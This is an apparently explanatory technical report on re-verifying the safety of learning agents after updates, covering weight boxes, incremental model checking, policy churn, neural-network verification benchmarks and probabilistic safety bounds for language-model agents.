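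The shape of the box also rules out many safe policies. Doubling the rover's hidden weights and halving its output weights leaves motor power unchanged for every slope, but it moves the hidden weights by 1, ten times as far as the box allows. The full set of safe weights can have long, slanting parts, and a box with sides parallel to the axes covers little of them.

The largest box is also not always the most useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that their search kept enlarging the box after its value for the next task had peaked. The search seemed to give more room to weights that hardly mattered while leaving almost none for the weights the next task needed. They now save several boxes during the search and later choose either the one closest to the proposed weights or the one that performs best in tests on new data.

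Knowing what the agent will have to learn helps a great deal. In a digit-recognition test, accuracy on the second task was 20% with an ordinary box. Freezing a few weights that were important for the first task raised it to as much as 39%. With a small sample of data from the second task, the search could give more room to the weights that mattered for that task, and accuracy reached 73%. However, the results varied widely between runs, and an agent adapting to a surprise, such as a broken wheel, won't have such a sample.

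### Moving the box

When the weights reach the edge of the box, they are still safe, so the checker can try to build a new box around them. Wei and Liu do this whenever the weights leave the old intervals. Anisimov and colleagues keep one box throughout training, but their method would also allow new ones. A new box always exists, though it may be tiny, because the current weights satisfy the probability requirement with some margin and a small enough change in the weights changes the probabilities only slightly.

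The size of the new box depends on the direction of learning. Suppose the rover's weights and constants all move to the riskiest corner of the original box, where each has grown in magnitude by 0.1. A new box calculated from the same two cases lets them move only about 0.015 further. If learning had reduced motor power, the new box could have been larger than the first. An agent whose learning keeps moving its weights and constants towards the limit will therefore need new boxes more and more often, because each will allow less learning than the last.

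Each new proof starts from the property or the labels, so errors don't build up from box to box. But searching for a box takes far longer than checking the current weights once. In one of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' runs, the box was still growing after 1,000 rounds. A box is worth computing if the agent can make hundreds of updates inside it, but if the agent leaves it after only a few, checking each update directly will usually be faster.

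## Deciding when to verify from scratch

Reusing an old proof saves no time if checking which parts still hold takes as long as proving everything again. This can happen when a learning step is large, when a small step has far-reaching consequences, or when many steps arrive together. An agent can measure the size of a step or count the steps in a batch before it starts checking, but it usually discovers the consequences only during the check.

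### One edge that opens a new region

Suppose the last search of a plan reached 10,000 joint states, and another 50,000 can be reached only through a transition that the team couldn't take. A learning step adds that transition by changing one table entry, but an incremental search for an invariance property then has to examine all 50,000 new states, compared with 60,000 for a full search.

If the earlier search marked R states and the edit opens N more, the speedup of the search is about

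(R + N)/N = 1 + R/N.

With R at 10,000, an edit that opens 10 states gives a speedup of about 1,000, and one that opens 50,000 gives 1.2.

The agent can't know N without searching, but it doesn't need to. As long as the marks are accurate, the incremental search visits only states that a full search would also visit. If the consequences spread, it does nearly as much work as a full search, but rarely more. For a finite-state plan, the incremental check is therefore still worth running when the consequences spread, though the speedup will probably be small.

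### What theory says about changing graphs

Sokolsky and Smolka's limit on incremental re-checks comes from the problem of tracking which points in a changing graph are reachable from a fixed start. *On the Computational Complexity of Dynamic Graph Problems* (Ramalingam and Reps, 1996) defines the size of a change to include both the edited edges and the points that become reachable or unreachable, and proves that no function of that size bounds the update time.

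Their proof assumes that the algorithm stores information only at individual points and edges, keeps no global index, and begins each update at the edit. To see why this matters, suppose two transitions lead from the start into opposite sides of a loop of 10,000 states, and a learning step deletes one of them. The team can still reach every state through the other entrance, so no answer changes. But the algorithm can't tell from nearby states whether another entrance exists, and it may have to follow the loop for thousands of states to find it.

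Additions alone don't cause this difficulty, because the search examines only newly reachable states, which count as part of the change. Gordon's method avoids the difficulty with deletions by leaving old marks in place, which causes some false alarms. The theorem applies to a checker that must keep exact marks after both additions and deletions.

Later results place no limit on what an algorithm can store, but they depend on unproved conjectures. Monika Henzinger, Sebastian Krinninger and colleagues (2015) proposed one in *Unifying and Strengthening Hardness for Dynamic Problems*. It can be stated as a game on a fixed n-by-n table of 0s and 1s. In each round, somebody picks some rows and some columns. Before the next round begins, the algorithm has to answer whether any picked row has a 1 in a picked column. The conjecture implies that no algorithm can answer n rounds in total time n³⁻ᵉ,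 for any fixed e above 0, even after polynomial-time preparation.

A re-checker for plans could play this game. Give the plan one state per row and one per column, with a transition from a row to a column wherever the table has a 1. In each round, edit the plan so that START leads to the picked rows and the picked columns lead to a forbidden state. The team can reach the forbidden state exactly when the answer is yes. A round takes at most 2n edits and one check. If each edit took time n¹⁻ᵉ and each check took n²⁻ᵉ, then n rounds would take

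n × (2n × n¹⁻ᵉ + n²⁻ᵉ) = 3n³⁻ᵉ,

which would contradict the conjecture. The plan has up to about m = n² transitions. So if the conjecture is true, no algorithm can always process an edit in time well below √m and also always answer a check in time well below m.

For a plan with a million transitions, √m is 1,000, so ignoring constant factors, this bound would still permit incremental checking to be a thousand times faster than verifying from scratch. The bound also concerns worst-case sequences of edits, which a learner may never produce, and it applies only to exact answers, so it doesn't limit checks that allow false alarms. Svozil (2021), in *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms*, gives conditional lower bounds for reachability queries in games and Markov decision processes, but not for models that change between queries.

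### When the weights move too far

For neural networks, reusing a stored search can make the next check slower than starting from scratch. Ugare and colleagues tested this by randomly changing every weight in their five image classifiers by 2%, 5% or 10%, then checking 100 properties for each network at each size of change. The table gives IVAN's average speedup.

| Classifier | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
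|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photos, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photos, wide | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photos, deep | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Incremental reverification was faster than a fresh check for all five networks after 2% updates, but slower for four of them after 10% updates. The geometric mean speedup falls from about 1.5 at 2% to 1.02 at 5% and 0.81 at 10%, so the break-even point for these networks is near 5%. The convolutional digit network had the largest speedup at 2% but the smallest at 5%, so a large speedup after small updates doesn't guarantee even a modest one after larger updates.

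Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% change is larger overall than the changes that rounding, pruning or fine-tuning usually cause. That makes 5% a cautious threshold for random changes, but not necessarily for learning, which changes the weights in a coordinated way.

None of the slow checks was unsound, since IVAN computes a new bound at every leaf. An outdated tree only wastes time, because it contains splits that the new network doesn't need. If the starting tree has S nodes and the finished tree has F, the number of bounds that IVAN computes is

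(S + 1)/2 + (F − S).

IVAN computes one bound for each starting leaf and one for each node it adds later. Suppose the stored tree has 41 nodes after pruning, 21 of them leaves, but a fresh check of the new network would need only 9 nodes. IVAN has to compute 21 bounds even if every leaf passes. If five leaves fail and one more split settles each of them, IVAN adds ten nodes and computes 31 bounds in total. If every bound takes equally long, the speedup is 9/31, or about 0.29. Under the same assumption, IVAN is always slower than a fresh check when the starting tree has at least twice as many nodes as a fresh proof needs, because it never removes nodes once the new check has begun.

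### How much one update changes a policy

Random changes to weights are weak evidence of how far real learning moves a policy. A more direct measure is "policy churn", the share of states in which the preferred action changes after an update. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured it in agents learning to play Atari games. These agents estimate the value of each action and prefer the one with the highest estimate. The researchers compared each network with a copy one update older, using states sampled from the agent's stored experience.

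The agent DoubleDQN changed its preferred action in about 9% of states after a single update, although each update used only 32 recorded steps of play. R2D2, an agent with a different design, changed it in about 6%. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

Churn also continues after performance stops improving. Late in training on the game Pong, each update still changed about 5% of the preferred actions. An engineer who waits for learning to settle before verifying the policy may therefore find that the policy keeps changing.

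Incremental checking after every update saves little time when each update changes many actions. Suppose a model has a million states and an update changes the action in 10% of them. A checker that stores upper bounds on risk would have to test 100,000 changed actions. Even if each had a 99.99% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them passed would be about 1 in 22,000. The agent would therefore need a slower, full check after almost every update. Because the speedup can't exceed 1/r when a fraction r of updates need a full check, the incremental check would save almost no time.

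This calculation is pessimistic in some ways. Stored experience isn't a uniform sample of all states, and a change from one safe action to another does no harm. Schaul and colleagues also found less churn when the gap in value between the best and second-best actions was larger. A policy whose unsafe actions all score far below its safe ones could churn a great deal without violating its property. However, most of the changes they saw were between actions with different effects, so a checker can't treat them as harmless.

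The amount of churn depends on how the agent learns. It dropped sharply when Schaul and colleagues replaced deep learning with a linear function. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024), Tang and Berseth found churn in several other algorithms, including PPO, and more of it in larger PPO networks. PPO limits how much an update changes the action probabilities, but only for states in the current training batch. The probabilities can move further in other states, so the agent still needs to be re-checked.

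Tang and Berseth reduced churn by penalizing changes to the network's outputs on a second batch of states, and this usually improved performance too. It may also be possible to reduce churn from *replay* methods, which retrain a network on old examples. In *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026), replay updates changed 4.39% of a classifier's predictions on its current batch, but only 0.33% when a mask isolated those predictions from the updates. That experiment didn't involve a policy. Less churn should leave a checker with fewer changed actions to test, but neither technique guarantees that any particular state stays safe.

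A more reliable arrangement is to let the agent act with a verified copy of the network while another copy learns. Schaul and colleagues separated the acting and learning networks for a different reason, to find out how much churn helps an agent explore. They kept most of the benefit when they copied the learning network to the acting one at least every 1,000 updates or so, although some games gained from more frequent copying. When they copied it only about every 7,500 updates, performance sometimes fell.

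If the agent copies its weights every 1,000 updates and verifies each copy before using it, a training run of 10 million updates needs 10,000 checks instead of 10 million. But the weights may change much more in 1,000 updates than in one, so IVAN's old tree may be less useful for each check.

### Many edits at once

A finite-state agent can also accumulate several edits before reverification. Gordon asks whether it is better to check such a batch one edit at a time, all together or from scratch, but doesn't answer the question. The question arises even for a simple change, such as adding an action to a state, because that may take several edits.

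Gordon's timings for 45-state agents can be used to estimate how long it would take to check a batch of edits together. The program would patch all the edited entries in the product table, then run one search that starts from every edit. The estimates in the table of results assume that patching time grows in proportion to the number of edits. For response properties, they also cautiously assume that the combined search takes as long as a full one.

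| Property | Edits in batch | One at a time | Together | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | 20 | 0.02 s | 0.02 s | 0.40 s |
| Invariance | 400 | 0.46 s | 0.46 s | 0.40 s |
| Response | 5 | 0.46 s | 0.19 s | 0.77 s |
| Response | 20 | 1.9 s | 0.22 s | 0.77 s |
| Response | 400 | 37 s | 0.90 s | 0.77 s |

For invariance properties, checking edits one at a time is faster than verifying from scratch for batches of up to about 350 edits. For response properties, it is faster only up to 8 edits, because each search covers so much of the plan. Checking the batch together raises that limit to about 330, since the program searches the plan once instead of once per edit. These limits are projections from single edits that all passed, and a more efficient full check would lower them.

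The combined search is sound for the same reason as a search after one edit. But the program must patch every entry before the search begins, because a dangerous run may use several edits.

Checking edits one at a time can reject a batch that is safe as a whole. If a learner adds a risky transition and then deletes the only path to it, the plan is unsafe after the first edit but safe after the second. The checker can avoid this by splitting each changed entry into a deletion and an addition, then handling all the deletions first. Every intermediate plan then allows only sequences that the old plan or the final plan allows. If the old and final plans satisfy the property, so does every intermediate plan, and a complete check will accept each edit. The agents should keep following the old plan until the whole batch has passed, since an intermediate plan may have dead ends.

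When a combined check fails, the agent still has to find which edit caused the failure. If a single edit out of 64 causes the failure whenever it is present, repeatedly halving the batch finds it in six more checks. But edits can interact. Two transitions that are harmless separately may form a forbidden loop together, so both halves of the batch can pass even though the whole batch fails. The edits the agent finally keeps therefore have to pass a check together.

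### A procedure for choosing

Engineers can combine these results into a routine for each learning step or batch:

1. Find out whether the old proof still applies. If the property changes, marks from the old search don't prove the new property. If the network architecture changes, a tree of neuron splits may refer to neurons that no longer exist. A new environment model can invalidate every stored result. Start over in these cases, unless it is possible to list exactly what changed and re-check that, as with a known change in a rover's slip rate.
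2. Measure the change. Set aside edits that need no check, then count the remaining table entries or the states whose action changed. For a neural policy, measure how far the weights have moved since the stored proof. Record this figure with the time each check takes, because the agent's own history is a better guide than a published break-even point. Proof templates need the same scrutiny, since they slow verification when few checks match them.
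3. Set a time limit for the incremental check. If a full check takes time T and the agent switches to it after waiting T/5, the total is at most 1.2T. A limit of T gives the incremental check longer to succeed, but the total can reach 2T.
4. If the records don't favour either method, run both. With two processors, the agent waits only for the faster one. With a single processor that alternates between them, it waits at most about twice as long as the faster check would take alone. A pass from either sound check is enough. A rejection from a test that raises false alarms isn't, so the full check has to continue.
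5. Refresh the stored proof from time to time with a full check. This removes stale marks and oversized trees, and it can catch an unsafe change that an earlier faulty re-check let through.

The best interval between refreshes depends on how quickly the stored proof loses its value. Suppose a full check takes T seconds and each incremental check takes g seconds longer than the one before. Over k learning steps, the refresh adds T/k seconds per step and the gradual slowdown adds about gk/2. The sum is smallest when

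k = √(2T/g).

If a full check takes 60 seconds and each re-check takes 0.3 seconds longer than the last, the agent should run a full check about every 20 steps. It can run one sooner if it has idle time, and it should run one immediately if a re-check suddenly takes much longer than expected from its records.

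## How large and how general a learned policy can be

An incremental check reuses an earlier proof, so it is impossible if no verifier can prove the property for the original agent, however small the learning steps are. Incremental reverification therefore has every limit of ordinary verification, including limits on the size of the network and the kind of property.

### How large the verified networks are

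The best evidence on size comes from an annual competition that runs research teams' verifiers on a shared set of problems. Thirteen verifiers took part in July 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows some of the networks. Their parameters are the weights and constants learned in training.

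| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | Flight is stable |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The system never leaves a safe set |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is acceptable in a range of encounters |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Slight changes to an image don't change its label |
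| Photo classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Same as above |
| Photo classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | Same as above |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change, which probably leaves most neurons fixed on or off, so the verifier has few cases to split. The vision transformers have far fewer parameters, but their designers had to make them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. These models classify only about 60% of images correctly, and the property being checked lets each pixel value change by at most 1/255 of its range.

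Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard bound-propagation programs have to fit the weights and the bound coefficients on one graphics processor. They adapt methods from large-scale training to spread this data over several processors. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a faster system for computing bounds, tested on networks as large as VGG-16, which has 13.6 million neurons. Even when a program can compute bounds for a large network, they can be too loose to prove anything.

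Even networks trained to be easy to verify can take a long time to verify. For one set of competition problems, researchers trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. About 5% of all checks timed out, including 14% of those on the hardest network. That network's 1,433 timed-out checks would take more than 16 days if run one at a time. Checking it from scratch after retraining would take similarly long. Reusing search trees, as IVAN does, might shorten the delay, but a check that timed out leaves no finished tree to reuse.

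The first proof also has to be correct, because Gordon's re-checks would carry a false one forward. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, and one for the winner. They count none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers. The competition's organizers hope eventually to require each tool to produce, along with its verdict, a proof that a separate program could check.

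### One decision or a whole course of behaviour

Most of the competition's problems concern a property of a single decision, such as "never choose forward when an obstacle is directly ahead" for a robot. To check such a property, the verifier needs only the network and a region of inputs. "Never hit an obstacle" is a property of a whole sequence of decisions, so the verifier also needs a model of how each action changes the robot's surroundings. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can pass a check at every step and still become unsafe as small errors build up.

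The verifier's own errors build up too. Suppose a rover is following a track, and x is its distance in metres from the centre line, with negative values to the left. It starts with x between −0.1 and 0.1. At each step the policy steers back by half the distance, so

new x = x − 0.5x = 0.5x.

The rover quickly approaches the centre, but a simple checker bounds its position and steering separately. The checker finds that the steering is between −0.05 and 0.05, so the new x is between −0.15 and 0.15. The calculated range grows by half at every step. After six steps it extends more than 1.1 metres to each side, although the rover is really within 2 millimetres of the centre. If the rover must stay within one metre of the centre, this checker can prove that it does for only five steps.

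Better methods track how the steering depends on the position, which solves this example. With a real network, the computed range is still somewhat too wide, and each step starts from the widened range of the previous step. Splitting the range into smaller pieces helps, but the number of pieces can grow rapidly.

To prove safety for all time, a checker uses a set of safe states that the agent can never leave. It must show that the set contains no forbidden state and that one step from any state in the set leads to a state in the set. For the rover, the set can be all positions between −0.1 and 0.1, split at zero. If x is between 0 and 0.1, the steering is between −0.05 and 0, so the new x is between −0.05 and 0.1. The other half is a mirror image. These two calculations prove that the rover stays within 10 centimetres of the centre forever. Gordon's marked states work in the same way.

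The competition's safety certificates apply this idea to control systems with two to six state variables. The benchmark combines a neural network that describes the safe set with the policy and a model of the system. The resulting single network has 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and an ordinary verifier can check the one-step condition on it for every state within fixed bounds. A successful check proves safety over an unlimited horizon. The main track had 12 of these problems, with an average time limit of about 90 seconds.

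After a learning step, the certificate can often stay the same. The checker retests the one-step condition with the new policy and can start from the old case splits. If the condition fails, the policy may be unsafe, or it may be safe but need a different certificate. Finding one can mean training a new certificate network, which is much more work than rechecking the old one.

A proof holds only for the model of the environment it uses. In the competition's quadrotor problem, that model is a small neural network that approximates the craft's motion. To extend the proof to a real quadrotor, engineers would need a limit on the approximation error and a proof that the craft stays in the safe set despite that error. The rover would stay inside its set even if its model were wrong by up to 0.05 metres at each step, because its true position after one step is within 0.05 metres of the centre.

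Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for comparing multi-step methods, and only three of the methods in their comparison table work over many steps. Policies with memory are even harder to verify because their next action depends on what they have already seen, so a proof has to cover every memory state that a real history could produce. There is no good way to distinguish those states from impossible ones, so a verifier may raise a false alarm based on a memory state the agent could never reach.

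### Extracting a smaller policy

If a network is too large to verify, engineers can train a decision tree to imitate it and verify the tree. They run the network in many situations, record its actions, and fit a tree to the records. The tree applies a series of simple tests to each input, such as whether the slope is above 0.3, to select an action. Each path through the tree corresponds to a region of inputs with the same action, so the verifier doesn't need bounds on any neurons.

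However, the proof covers only the tree. If the tree and the network agree on 99% of decisions and their disagreements are independent, the chance that they agree on 100 decisions in a row is about 37%. A single disagreement can also take the agent into a state that the tree would never have reached.

The simplest solution is to deploy the tree, although it may perform worse than the network. Engineers could instead try to prove that the two always agree, but that means verifying the large network, which is what they wanted to avoid. They could also use the network's action when the proof allows it and the tree's action otherwise. This needs a filter that runs all the time and a proof that covers every mixture of the two policies.

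*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) describes a system that checks a list of rules written by a large language model and deploys the finished list unchanged. The model checker PRISM has up to 900 seconds for each check, and a timeout counts as a failure to verify. The proof is about the rules, so the language model itself does not need to be verified. The researchers also converted decision trees and reinforcement-learning policies into rule lists to check them the same way.

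Extracting a new decision tree after each learning step can make a small change in the network look large. If the tree's first test changes, everything below it may change too, even if the network behaves almost as before. It would usually be better to keep the old tree and change only the actions at the leaves where the network now acts differently. In a finite model, the checker could then list the affected states and test the stored risk bounds there.

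### Restricting learning to explicit rules

Garrone proposes building the controller from a finite set of rules instead of extracting rules from a network. The proposal is for business software agents, which companies can often demonstrate but can't safely deploy because they can't adequately check the output. Companies can send an agent's actions through approved software and require human permission for some of them, but Garrone points out that a controller can still choose badly within those limits, for example by overreacting to noisy signals.

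In Garrone's procedure, as in Gordon's plans, every learning step is an explicit edit. Each kind of failure has a predefined set of possible repairs, and logs record the reasons for the controller's decisions.

Garrone's inventory experiment tested repaired controllers only in simulation, so it doesn't prove that they satisfy any property. Each simulation has a seed, a number that determines its random events, and a controller that passes with the tested seeds may fail with another. If engineers use the same seeds to judge many repairs, a bad repair may pass by luck. The tests also can't show that the simulation matches a real business. If a language model supplied the facts that the rules use, engineers would need to check separately for its mistakes.

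*Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) also describes an agent that learns explicit rules. The agent accepts a new condition for use in its rules only if the condition works on stored records of past behaviour and improves at least one measured result without breaking protected results. This check guards against known mistakes, but the records can't cover every situation.

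Explicit rules make a stronger check possible. If engineers can write a finite model of the warehouse, a model checker can examine every sequence that the rules allow, and later re-checks can start from the states where an edit changes the action. Even a small edit may affect many states. With 100 possible stock levels and 100 possible cash levels, the model has 10,000 states, and a one-line edit that moves a rule for low stock to the top of the list could change the action in half of them.

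### Proofs about language-model agents

An agent controlled by a language model reads instructions and other text, then writes replies or calls software tools. Some properties of these agents are easy to state exactly, such as "never send a payment before a person has approved it", which restricts the order of tool calls, and "never output a word on this list", which restricts text. Others, such as "never give harmful advice", have no exact definition.

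Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* by using an "oracle" that labels each response as harmful or harmless. The oracle can be a list of forbidden words, another neural network or a human moderator. Once part of a response is harmful, the response counts as harmful however it continues, so staying harmless is an invariance property. Any guarantee depends on the oracle's labels, so if a classifier labels a dangerous instruction as harmless, the proof will treat it as harmless too.

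Existing proofs about the weights of language models cover much less than an agent's behaviour:

- In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. They certify features of its internal behaviour for small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt. These changes are only 3% to 7% as large as the change needed to turn one token, a word or part of a word, into its nearest neighbour. The certificates therefore hardly extend beyond the original prompt. Results that span several layers also rely on a sampled estimate of one error term, with a safety factor added.
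- *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a check of a circuit with three connections that closes quotation marks in a model of GPT-2's size. The check covers 1,280 prompts. The researchers first removed part of the network and replaced some of its components with short programs, and they say that they aren't trying to verify whole language models.
- Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, develop formal certificates against changes such as replacing words with synonyms. Their applications include detecting toxic text and reducing gender bias.

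None of these results covers what an agent would do across all the prompts, documents and tool results it might encounter. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) relate transformers to a type of automaton that assigns numbers to sequences, which could let researchers apply older verification methods. They say language models are currently verified mainly by empirical probing and testing. So a developer who retrains a language-model agent usually has no proof of its overall behaviour to reuse.

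Even the narrow certificates take a long time to renew. Zhang and colleagues' method took about 2,700 seconds per example on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. Repeating it for 1,000 prompts after an update would take about a month if the checks ran one at a time.

Developers can avoid this problem for some properties by proving that they hold for any weights. *SEVerA* describes a system in which a language model writes a program that can call other models. Before training adjusts those models' parameters, a verifier proves that the program meets its hard constraints for every possible parameter value. No training step can break the constraints, so developers never need to recheck them. SafeAdapt, by contrast, has to keep the weights inside a box.

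Such a proof can't depend on anything the model has learned, so the surrounding program has to enforce the constraint whatever the model produces. That program could block every payment that lacks an approval, but it couldn't ensure that the approved payments were sensible. Within these limits, the approach is the closest equivalent that language-model agents have to Gordon's safe edits. *SEVerA* reports no violations of the constraints in its tests, which included agents that had to follow a company's policies when using tools.

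Many other checks on language-model agents examine one run at a time. In *VReAct* (2026), for example, a separate component can reject an agent's output, and the agent must obey the verdict. *VReAct* does not claim formal guarantees, because each check judges a single output rather than everything the agent might do.

### What repeated tests can establish

For most properties of a retrained language model, developers have to rely on tests. Suppose they sample n responses to one prompt and the oracle labels all of them harmless. Nazeri and colleagues give a standard upper bound on the probability of a harmful response:

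1 − (α/2)^(1/n),

where α is the chance of error that the developers accept. With 1,000 harmless responses and α = 0.01, the bound is about 0.53%. To get it down to one in a million, they would need about 5.3 million responses without a single harmful one.

This bound applies only to the tested prompt. Testing prompts drawn at random from a large collection gives an estimate of the average risk over that collection, but a rare prompt could still produce a harmful response almost every time. A proof over a region of inputs rules out such prompts within that region.

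The chance of a statistical error can also grow over many updates. If developers test 100 successive versions and each bound has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 63%. They can reduce this by requiring higher confidence in each test, which takes more samples. A sound check doesn't have this problem, however many updates developers make.

The old samples don't give a valid bound for the new model because they came from different weights. A smaller update to the weights doesn't by itself reduce the number of new samples the formula requires, whereas a smaller change to a finite-state plan often leaves less to re-check.

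Developers can still reuse the oracle's labels, because a label describes the text of a response, not the model that produced it. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful responses to a fixed prompt and add up the model's exact probabilities for them, which gives a proven lower bound on the risk. After an update, developers could calculate the new model's total for the same responses without searching again. If that total were 0.4%, the new model would produce a harmful response to that prompt at least 0.4% of the time. To avoid double counting, developers would have to leave out any saved response that begins with another saved response.

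This re-check can prove that an update is dangerous, but not that it is safe. The total could fall almost to zero because the model has learned to avoid the saved responses, even though it has become more likely to produce other harmful ones that nobody has found.
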